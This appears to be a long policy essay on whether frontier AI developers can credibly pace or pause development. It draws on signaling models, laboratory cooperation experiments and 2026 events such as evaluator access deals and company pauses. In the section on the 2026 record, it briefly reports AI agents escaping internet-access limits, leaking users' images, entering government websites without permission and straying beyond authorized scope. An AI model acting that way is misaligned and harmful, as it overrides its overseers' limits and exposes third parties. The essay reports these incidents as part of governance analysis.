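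Patell and Guest argue that sunk and installment costs are poor signals of restraint for a state that might gain overwhelming power from AI. An aggressive state has more to gain from appearing restrained than a restrained state does, because it can exploit the trust later. It will therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained state would make.

Rival developers can face the same problem. A careful developer gains 5 if a rival trusts it and both pause (10 instead of 5). A reckless developer gains 6.4 if it races while a trusting rival pauses (14.4 instead of 8). If a signal lowers both types' payoffs by the same amount, the reckless developer will be willing to send it whenever the careful one is. The three-month pause avoids this problem only because it lowers the reckless developer's payoff by 8, more than the 6.4 it would gain.

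Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising, such as resources that a third party holds in escrow until the promise is kept. A deposit of 5 would cost a developer almost nothing if it paused as promised, but would outweigh the 4.4 that a reckless developer gains by racing past a paused rival. They warn that, as with reputation, the gains from cheating may outgrow any practical deposit. They also warn that states have little experience with escrow, though companies are more used to it.

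### The exchange over outside evaluators

In September 2026, one leading developer made a unilateral move on access for outside evaluators, and another promised to match it. OpenAI had allowed independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but the employee-like access that Amodei and Altman promised on 12 September went further.

Fearing leaks of trade secrets, both companies then sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

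OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the projects but argued that they did not fulfill Altman's pledge.

| | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Materials and staff needed for each agreed project |
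| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No access to internal chat, and limits on whom assessors can talk to |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Specific questions, such as misbehavior in one large training run |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions that METR may criticize publicly | Varies: Apollo will publish two reports, while Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

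OpenAI's projects are also short. Apollo's lasts four months, and Transluce's first one lasts six weeks. According to thezvi, none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main purpose of embedded evaluators. Anthropic also gives some evaluators less freedom than it gives METR. NDTV reports that SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

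By early December, the team embedded at Anthropic had apparently not published an assessment. METR's list of updates from late November shows none, though the list is incomplete. METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this work began well before the pledge and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

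The reports still show what outsiders with extensive access can and can't tell the public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of Anthropic's faster progress could help other developers speed up.

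### What the evaluators cost and what rivals could infer

Giving evaluators offices and laptops costs a large company little. A more serious concern is that evaluators may leak secrets. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Evaluators may also publish something damaging, and because this is more likely at a reckless company, a developer's decision to grant access can be a useful signal of its intentions.

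Suppose a company gains 5 if rivals believe it is careful, loses 1 by hosting evaluators, and loses 10 if they find something damaging. If evaluators have a 10% chance of doing so at a careful company and a 70% chance at a reckless one, the careful company's expected loss is 2 and the reckless company's is 8. Only the careful company lets them in. If restrictions on the evaluators reduce the chance at the reckless company to 30%, its expected loss falls to 4 and it lets them in too. Restrictions can therefore weaken the signal even if everything the evaluators publish is true.

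By this standard, rivals could learn more from Anthropic's terms than from OpenAI's. But OpenAI's narrower terms do not prove that it is reckless, because it may worry more about trade secrets or the legal consequences of what evaluators might find. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI around the time of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Even a careful company might hesitate to let outsiders publish freely during such a case.

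OpenAI said that its agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord, which both companies had signed in September. A step that a company has already promised the government to take reveals less about its character than one it takes unprompted. OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired see the agreements as a retreat from that pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why the company was still negotiating over access that Altman had already promised, and getting no good answer.

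Even full access would not show whether Anthropic would pause if OpenAI did, because a company can be open about its risks and still prefer to race. Evaluators may also find it hard to reach firm conclusions about those risks. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standardized safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify.

Information meant to reassure rivals can also alarm them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before then. A competitor could see that as a reason to hurry, whatever it thinks of Anthropic's intentions.

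### Marketing or strategic retreat

Skeptics think restraint may be advertising, or a way for a company to present a delay it needed anyway as a matter of principle. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asks whether the September calls for a slowdown were "a safety pause or a strategic retreat", and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for market dominance before selling shares. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that strict rules would let established developers shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

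Tech Trenches gives the most detailed argument that restraint is marketing. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its six-week training delay became news, and its new products had come out on schedule that autumn. The newsletter acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the rise was due to the delay, because index funds also had to buy the stock that day. It had dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did so as "a pledge that never has to be kept". Signaling theory supports that criticism. If a pledge requires no sacrifice until every rival slows down, and the company making it expects that at least one never will, a reckless company can make it as easily as a careful one.

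Good publicity can also make an actual pause less informative. Suppose any company that pauses gains 4 from investors, customers and recruits as a result of the publicity. The three-month pause then lowers a reckless developer's payoff by 4 instead of 8, which is less than the 5 it gains if its rival believes it is careful. Careful and reckless developers therefore both pause, and the rival can't use the pause to tell them apart.

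Amodei replies that the delay was a real sacrifice. Freedom Bunker quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's findings give this some support. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead, whereas a company making a strategic retreat would probably be struggling. However, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. It could use or release those while it delayed the next one, so it would lose less by waiting.

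One might also expect rivals to copy delays if they brought publicity at no cost, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. This is only weak evidence that a delay is costly, because Google may have expected less publicity from coming second.

Restraint can be evidence of a developer's intentions even when its motives are partly commercial. A careful company may pause partly because it expects customers or recruits to approve, and the fear of losing their approval may help keep it to its word. A rival can treat restraint as evidence of care only if a reckless company would have been less likely to show it. I think a reckless company could easily have delayed a training run by six weeks, especially if it had new models in reserve. It would have had more to fear from giving six outsiders access to its internal systems and the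 right to publish what they found.

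## What experiments on conditional cooperation show

Most of the models so far assume that each developer works out its best response and follows it. In laboratory experiments, many people cooperate when they could earn more by refusing, and others miss gains they could have had by trusting each other. Most of these experiments use students playing for small sums, so they are a better test of how conditional promises work than of what an AI company would do.

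### Matching others, but not quite

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative*, studied 44 students in Zurich in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. A contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so it earned the group 1.6 but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. The students played only once. Each filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The answers could determine real payments.

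A purely selfish player would enter 21 zeros, and 13 students (30%) did. Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Only four of them matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less than the others did. Another six students roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more.

This shortfall is enough to make cooperation break down over time. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) had 140 students fill in the same table and play ten rounds, with new groups each round. Based on their tables, 55% of the students were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by about 0.64 a round, to roughly 2.

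Free riders sped up the decline, but contributions would have fallen without them. On average, the students' tables had them give about 1 token plus 0.425 for each token the others gave. If everyone followed that rule and expected others to give what they gave in the last round, contributions would fall from 8 to 4.4, then to 2.8, and settle near 1.7. The real decline was slower, partly because people changed their expectations gradually. When Fischbacher and Gächter simulated players who gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed near 8.

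A promise to slow down if rivals do could decay in the same way. If each developer slows down 90% as much as the others did in the previous period, only 59% of the original slowdown remains after five periods, and every developer can sincerely claim to be following the rest. A promise to stop specified training runs leaves less room to fall slightly short. The decline may be reversible, since the economist James Andreoni found in 1988 that contributions recovered when the experiment was restarted.

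### Large groups and pairs

In an assurance game, each player does best by matching the others, but cooperating still requires confidence that they will cooperate too. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports one of the best-known tests, and Crawford (1991) describes its design in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without communicating. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each student therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

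Within ten rounds, 72% of the students were choosing the lowest effort. When the experimenters made effort free, 96% chose the highest effort by the fifth round, which shows that the students had understood the game. When the experimenters charged for effort again, 84% were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds.

Some of the same students then played in pairs. Of those who kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds, while those who changed partners every round showed no clear trend.

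Choosing a high effort requires more confidence in each other member when the group is larger, which helps explain the difference. Suppose a student considers only efforts 7 and 1. Choosing 7 is better if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is above 50%. The student therefore has to be more than 50% sure of one partner in a pair, about 84% sure of each of the others in a group of five, and about 95% sure of each in a group of 15. A few frontier developers that deal with each other repeatedly are closer to the fixed pairs than to the large groups. They lose this advantage if the pause also depends on many smaller companies that could catch up.

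In a related experiment, pay depended on the group's median effort, so one low choice could not ruin the outcome for everyone. Groups of nine almost always settled at the median they had started with. This suggests that a joint pause that starts well is much more likely to last if it can tolerate one developer that keeps racing.

### When messages help

Robert Aumann argued that an announcement may carry no information when the speaker wants the listener to cooperate whatever the speaker plans to do. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this with 252 participants in Barcelona. In most sessions, one member of each pair sent the other a written message stating the choice they intended to make. The participants played ten rounds and changed partners between rounds.

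| Game and order of events | Senders who announced cooperation | Of these, senders who cooperated | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game, no message | – | – | 16% |
| Assurance game, message before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Assurance game, message after choice | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

In the riskiest assurance game, cooperating was worthwhile only if a player was at least 87.5% sure that the other would cooperate, almost exactly the confidence required in the earlier example of two AI companies. Senders who announced cooperation followed through 89% of the time, so believing them was only just worthwhile, yet 86% of pairs cooperated.

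Messages were much less effective when senders had already made their choice. Using a strict statistical test, Charness could not distinguish that case from having no messages. Companies may plan training runs and order chips long before their executives speak. An executive who calls for restraint after approving the next run is in much the same position as these senders.

Messages do not always produce cooperation, even when players send them before choosing what to do. In an earlier experiment by Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton, both players in an assurance game sent messages simultaneously. Players announced cooperation 81% of the time but cooperated only 42% of the time. Charness used the same payoffs with written messages from one player, and 84% of pairs cooperated. He could not tell whether the number of senders, the use of paper or the choice of participants explained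 the difference.

Announcements by both players can also greatly increase cooperation. Russell Cooper and colleagues (1992) studied an assurance game in which a player who did not intend to cooperate gained nothing by misleading the other. In the later rounds, both players cooperated 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player sent a message and 90% when both did. But an AI company that plans to race gains if its rivals pause, so its announcements deserve less trust than those in Cooper's game.

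*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words* compares messages with information about a partner's previous choice. Messages were more effective than observation in games where they should be credible, and less effective in other games. This suggests that developers in an assurance game could gain a lot from exchanging announcements, while those in a prisoner's dilemma would do better to invest in monitoring.

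### The chance of another round

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma, but players have to learn this. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability that the players knew. Most participants played many games, each against one partner.

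The table gives their estimates of how often players cooperate in the first round of a game where the gain from cheating is half the gain from mutual cooperation.

| Chance of another round | First game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 81% |

In experiments with repeated games, beginners hardly responded to the chance of another round, while experienced players responded strongly. AI companies have no practice games in which to gain that experience. They have competed over many products, but never over a pause whose failure could be irreversible.

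Dal Bó and Fréchette also find that cooperation can be an equilibrium without most people choosing it. It becomes common only when it is worthwhile even for players who are quite unsure what their partner will do. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between AI companies, a grim trigger could sustain a pause once the weight on the future reached 0.69. But if a company thinks its rival will either use the same trigger or always race, using the trigger is worthwhile at that weight only if the company is almost certain the rival will use it too. At a weight of 0.855, the company has to be 37% sure, and at 0.95 only 12%.

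In that prisoner's dilemma, the gain from cheating is 2.2 times the gain from pausing together, a much stronger temptation than in the table. Even at a weight of 0.95, the survey's estimates imply that only about 39% of experienced players would cooperate in the first round. If two players decided independently, both would cooperate only about 15% of the time. These are rough estimates for students, but they suggest that the condition δ ≥ 0.69 greatly overpredicts cooperation.

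### A shared disaster and an unknown threshold

In all these experiments, failure only meant lower earnings. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) added the risk of a disaster in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Each member of a six-student group received €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept the money they had not contributed. Otherwise, everyone risked losing all of it.

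A student who paid an equal share of the target kept €20. The table compares this with the average result if nobody contributed.

| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Average amount each student keeps if nobody contributes | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

People were much more willing to contribute when the danger was high, as the assurance game predicts. But even when the risk of loss was 90%, half the groups failed, although cooperating would have left each student with €20 instead of an expected €4. Agreeing that a disaster is likely therefore makes restraint easier but doesn't guarantee it.

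In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg compared uncertainty about how much damage a disaster would do with uncertainty about the threshold, the amount players had to collect to prevent it. Players who knew the threshold usually avoided the disaster, even if they did not know how bad it would be. When the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, cooperation collapsed.

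For example, suppose five firms must together give up 50 units of progress to avoid a disaster in which each would lose the equivalent of 30 units. If the other four have given up 40 in total, the last firm will give up 10 to avoid losing 30. It will do the same if the loss could be anything from 10 to 50, provided the loss averages 30 and the firm cares only about the average.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Giving up one more unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which saves the firm only 0.3 on average. The firm therefore gives up nothing, even though that unit would save all five firms 1.5 in total, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma. If the range is only 20 units wide, each unit given up saves the firm 1.5, which makes it worthwhile. In this example, giving up a unit is worthwhile only when the range is narrower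 than 30.

Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line in a second experiment in 2014. Players often avoided the disaster when uncertainty about the threshold was small, but almost never when it was large. Developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pace successfully partly because they know where the safety threshold lies. Real developers don't know this, which seems to be the most serious concern the experiments raise. An agreed limit, such as a cap on computing power per training run, gives developers something definite to coordinate on, but it helps only if each of them still believes that exceeding it is dangerous.

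### Pledges that need enough members

Experiments with minimum-participation rules suggest that people care whether others stay outside. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl (2009) let players form an organization that would penalize members for not contributing. Players mostly formed organizations that included everyone. They often rejected smaller ones that would have made the members better off, because outsiders would have benefited without contributing. Players showed the same resentment of outsiders in the experiments mentioned earlier, where they chose the participation threshold themselves.

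In the earlier example with five firms, three signatories each gain 1 while each outsider gains 9. A purely self-interested firm would accept this, but many participants in laboratory experiments would not. If developers react the same way, the pledge will need a higher trigger than the theory suggests, which gives each developer more power to block it.

### Games about an AI race

The few experiments framed as AI races have important limits. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players took more risks when they fell behind. But each round of that game is a deadlock, so it does not directly test whether two developers would keep a joint pause that suits both.

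*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which participants act for governments and AI companies. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. The sessions provide evidence about which problems people notice when they try to cooperate, but they cannot show how likely an agreement is to hold, because facilitators ran them without controlled comparisons and the game's designers decided how dangerous racing would be.

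Researchers have also used language models as players. Elif Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that GPT-4 did well for itself in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but kept defecting after its partner defected once. It was also poor at taking turns in a game where the players preferred different outcomes. GPT-4 is now an old model, and it had nothing at stake. Such results are weak evidence about how a company's managers would behave, though they could matter if companies let AI systems negotiate or monitor a pause for them.

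### Students and companies

Companies make decisions in groups, and psychologists have often found that groups compete more than individuals do in a single prisoner's dilemma. John Kagel and Peter McGee (2016) found that teams of two at first cooperated less than individuals in repeated dilemmas, but with experience they soon cooperated more. In assurance games, the evidence suggests that groups do better than individuals. Francesco Feri, Bernd Irlenbusch and Matthias Sutter (2010) had 825 participants play six coordination games and found that teams coordinated much more efficiently than individuals.

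There is less evidence about managers. David Cooper (2006) found that experienced managers were faster than undergraduates at getting a group out of a coordination failure. But the managers in his experiment were trying to get employees of one firm to work harder together, not dealing with a competitor.

The small stakes are a larger problem. The students in Zurich earned about $21 in the first experiment, while a lead in AI could be worth many billions. Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler (2012) provide some evidence on larger sums from the British television show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants each decide whether to split a prize or try to take it all. The prizes averaged more than $20,000, and about half the contestants chose to split. But the researchers found little sign that contestants were more likely to split when they could expect the other to do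 so, which is the behavior a conditional pause relies on. These contestants met once, in front of an audience, and had no shared disaster to avoid.

Unequal positions also make cooperation harder. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) cite several experiments in which groups reached the efficient outcome less often when members valued the common good differently. Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues (2011) found a similar effect in a game like Milinski's when some players started with less money than others. Groups did better when richer players contributed more early on, and nonbinding pledges also helped. This suggests asking the leading AI developer to make the first and largest concession, even though it may have the most to lose.

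## How far AI companies behave as the models assume

Most of the models treat an AI company as a unitary actor, meaning a single decision-maker with stable aims that chooses the best way to achieve them. But a company contains executives, researchers, investors and lawyers who want different things, and its leaders may change their minds or leave. Students in laboratory experiments fit the assumption better, because they usually decide alone and keep the same aims until the session ends.

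### Three explanations of a company's decision

The political scientist Graham Allison questioned this assumption in a 1969 article on the Cuban missile crisis and in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971). He explained the crisis in three ways, as the result of rational choices by governments, of organizational routines, and of bargaining among officials. Each kind of explanation fits something that happened at AI companies in 2026.

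The rational-actor model fits Anthropic's general position. In his November essay, Amodei rejected a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but still wanted the industry to slow down. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), argues that holding both views makes sense for a company that trusts itself more than its rivals. Suppose Anthropic expects an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of building it first, staying in the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. A joint slowdown that gave every developer an 85% chance would be better still.

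This calculation assumes that competition from Anthropic doesn't make its rivals hurry. If that competition lowers every developer's chance by seven percentage points, Anthropic would do slightly better to stop. In his reply to the essay, thezvi accepts that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices, but objects that its attempt to lead also makes them race toward superintelligence.

Allison's organizational model explains actions as the output of standard procedures. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out their missile sites as they did at home and at first did not camouflage them, which helped American analysts identify them. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 also looks like the output of a procedure. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI found that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, then paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. OpenAI's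 framework already tied safeguards to such findings, so one can explain the pause without knowing what the company expected its rivals to do.

Procedures can make a company's promise more reliable, because the company doesn't reconsider each time whether keeping it is still in its interest, but they also take time. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a competitor clause deterred cheating only if the other company resumed racing within 3.75 months. A company that needs two months to discover a breach, one to approve a response and one to reassemble its staff and computing power would take four months, which is too slow for its clause to deter cheating.

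A procedure's effect also depends on how staff apply it. Freedom Bunker reports that, under a rule Amodei described in November, Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help develop later ones, but exempts safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capabilities.

In Allison's bargaining model, officials with different interests may settle on something that none of them would have chosen alone. The July employee statement, which asked only for preparation, is an example. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that the statement does not spell out the worst dangers, so people could sign it without agreeing on how great the risks were or whether it was time to slow down. Its author would have gone further. The argument continued inside the companies. In September, Sam Altman said that pacing had been "a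 primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks, as quoted by the blogger Manton Reece in a post also called *Pacing the Frontier*.

Internal bargaining can also make a company's aims unstable. In the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose that every six months new leaders or a shift among factions might end a company's commitment, after which both companies race. If each company gives the next round a weight of 0.95, the joint pause still holds as long as the chance of this happening is below about 15% for each company. The models therefore allow for a fair amount of instability, though at that limit the pause would last less than two years on average.

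### Bargaining with rivals and with one's own side

A chief executive who wants a joint pause has to persuade rivals and colleagues at the same time. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem for governments in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). In his two-level game, a leader bargains with other leaders but also needs people at home to accept the result. The agreements they would accept form what Putnam called the leader's win-set. Two leaders can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

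Suppose one company's investors would accept a joint pause of up to four months, while its rival's researchers would oppose anything shorter than three months as pointless. The two companies can agree on a pause of three to four months. If the first company then sells shares to the public and its new investors will accept at most two months, no agreement is possible, even if both chief executives still want one.

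A narrow win-set can also strengthen a negotiator. If the original investors would accept only three months instead of four, the first chief executive could refuse a fourth month by pointing to them, much as Schelling's house buyer gained by binding himself. But if both sides understate what their own people will accept, they may miss an agreement that would have suited everyone.

Altman has had to work at both levels. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that he explained to employees three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. It predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to pace its technology and harder still to get every frontier developer to agree on a method. The meeting is evidence that Altman wanted his staff to understand the proposals, but it doesn't show that they could have vetoed one.

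Anthropic also had to satisfy its investors. According to Tech Trenches, the company listed the pretraining delay among its business risks in its prospectus of 26 October and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the same delay as a step toward the laws he was proposing.

Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a leader chooses to break an agreement, from involuntary defection, in which the leader's own side refuses to carry it out. OpenAI's handling of its agreements with outside evaluators, which were narrower than Altman's pledge, could be an example of either. The threat of retaliation deters a leader who is tempted to cheat, but it has less effect on one who can't deliver. The threat may still help in that case by giving people inside the company an argument for keeping the agreement.

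### What a simple model has to predict

Economists have a standard defense of models that leave out how decisions are made. In 1953 Milton Friedman compared firms to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he had solved the equations of motion, though he hasn't. Friedman thought economists should judge a theory by its predictions.

Some predictions hold even if people choose at random, as Gary Becker showed in 1962. Suppose shoppers have $100 each and spend a random share of it on apples. If an apple costs $1, they buy 50 on average. If it costs $2, they buy 25. Demand falls because the same money buys fewer apples, regardless of how the shoppers think.

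On one view, a model of AI companies needs to predict only which way their behavior will change. A larger penalty for racing past a paused rival should make cheating less common, even if much of what companies do comes from office politics and routine.

The defense is weaker when the direction depends on which game the companies are playing. A company whose rival pauses should pause too in an assurance game, but race in chicken. If two equilibria exist, the payoffs alone don't predict which one the companies will reach, so an argument between two executives might decide it. Some economists add that competition eliminates firms that fail to maximize profit, but that process needs time and many firms. The frontier has only a few developers, and investors have kept some of them going through large losses.

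Irving observes that companies seldom act on ambiguous, strategic evidence. A rival's pause is evidence of this kind because it may be partial, temporary or false, whereas a company can see its own test results, a fine or a lawsuit fairly directly. The models might therefore correctly predict how companies respond to danger and penalties but not how they respond to one another, which a conditional promise relies on.

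### The record of 2026

The table compares what the leading developers did and said from August to November 2026 with what the models would lead one to expect.

| Date | Act | Stated condition or reason | Did it depend on rivals? | Duration | What the models would expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses training of models meant for release and delays its largest run | Tighter security and more safety tests | No | Two weeks for the pause; the largest run waits until 28 August | A short pause if continuing is costly for the company itself |
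| August | Anthropic pauses higher-risk training | Better controls after incidents with its own agents | No | Several weeks | The same |
| 12 September | Altman, Musk and Hassabis agree with Amodei's call to slow down | No binding condition | Not as a promise | None stated | Agreement, since each gains if the others slow down |
| Mid-September | Zuckerberg rejects an industry-wide slowdown | Each company already has reason to be careful | No | Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months | Refusal by a company that sees less danger or expects to gain by racing |
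| Late September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | New safeguards after its agents broke restrictions | No | No clear public end date | A pause until continuing costs less than stopping |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | No | GPT-6.2 Astra is out by 19 November | A delay if a faulty product would harm its maker |
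| 9–19 November | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI release new models | None | No | – | Continued competition, since no promise prevents it |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has delayed pretraining | A higher standard of alignment and security | No | At least six weeks | No delay while rivals race, unless the loss is small or restraint pays in other ways |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | Shared standards for all developers | Yes, but it is a proposal | None stated | Support for joint limits that remove the disadvantage of caution |

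OpenAI gave the length of its August delays in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the changes but told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

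The September pause followed several breaches. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish article, describes how an agent in a training task got around limits on its internet access, reached a public chatbot service and caused a leak of users' images. OpenAI's agents had also entered government websites without permission. That same month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

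### Why a company might stop while its rivals race

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, a company does better to race if its rival is racing. But OpenAI stopped some of its training in August and September while others continued. This can fit the models if they include a danger they mostly leave out, an accident that harms the company responsible much more than its rivals.

Suppose a month of training is worth 1 to a company and carries a 5% chance of another breach, which would cost it 30 in lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. The expected loss of 1.5 is larger than the gain, so the company pauses regardless of what its rivals do. It resumes once better safeguards bring the chance below about 3.3%. A company that reasons this way will pause after an embarrassing incident, but may keep racing despite the risk of a much larger catastrophe that would mostly harm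 other people.

OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that it paused in September "at a real competitive cost". It is hard to judge how much the pause set OpenAI back. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released by 19 November, scored three points below Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and one point above Google's Gemini 4 Neon on Artificial Analysis's index of model capability, according to figures given by the blogger Mowshowitz. OpenAI was therefore still close to the front, though it might have been ahead without the pause.

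Anthropic's delay is harder to explain with the models, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. It could still have been worthwhile if it reassured regulators and recruits or if Anthropic lost little by waiting. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved its computing power to a later stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably provoke a whistleblower.

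Earlier in the year, Anthropic had held back a model for longer. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company kept Mythos from release between February and June, and likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic could continue its research during the delay because it was holding back a finished model.

### Why these pauses do not test a conditional promise

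Testing the promise "we pause if you pause" requires observing what a company does after its rival pauses, while its own view of the danger stays the same. An incident inside the company changes its view of the danger but not its rivals' behavior. OpenAI would have had the same reason to stop in September even if it had never considered what other developers might do.

OpenAI's pause could still have shown how other companies respond to a rival's restraint. Anthropic decided on its delay no later than 26 October, about a month after OpenAI stopped, so it could have been following OpenAI. Dearnaley suggests that Anthropic may have found it easier to wait because OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time and Chinese developers were falling behind. But Amodei gave a different reason, and Anthropic had not promised to match OpenAI. The timing is weak evidence that a company is more likely to hold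 back when its rivals do, as it would be in an assurance game.

Google's four Gemini 4 releases suggest that it did not follow, but this is uncertain. A model released in November has probably completed much of its training earlier, so a developer can slow its training in September and still release several models that autumn.

The end of OpenAI's pause was also unclear. After OpenAI's November statement, Webtekno wrote that nobody outside the company could say whether the pause was still in force. A rival that had promised to stay paused as long as OpenAI did would not have known when it could resume.

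OpenAI also had trouble finding out what its rivals were doing, and wrote that it was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". This fits Irving's claim that companies seldom act on strategic evidence, but suggests a partly different cause, which is that they lack good evidence about their rivals. They might respond to rivals more often if they had it.

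### Amodei's two essays and the replies

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on chips. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which was the only one it could take alone.

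Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver so that American companies could coordinate. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman said that the shift toward safety would have a downside but was worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies.

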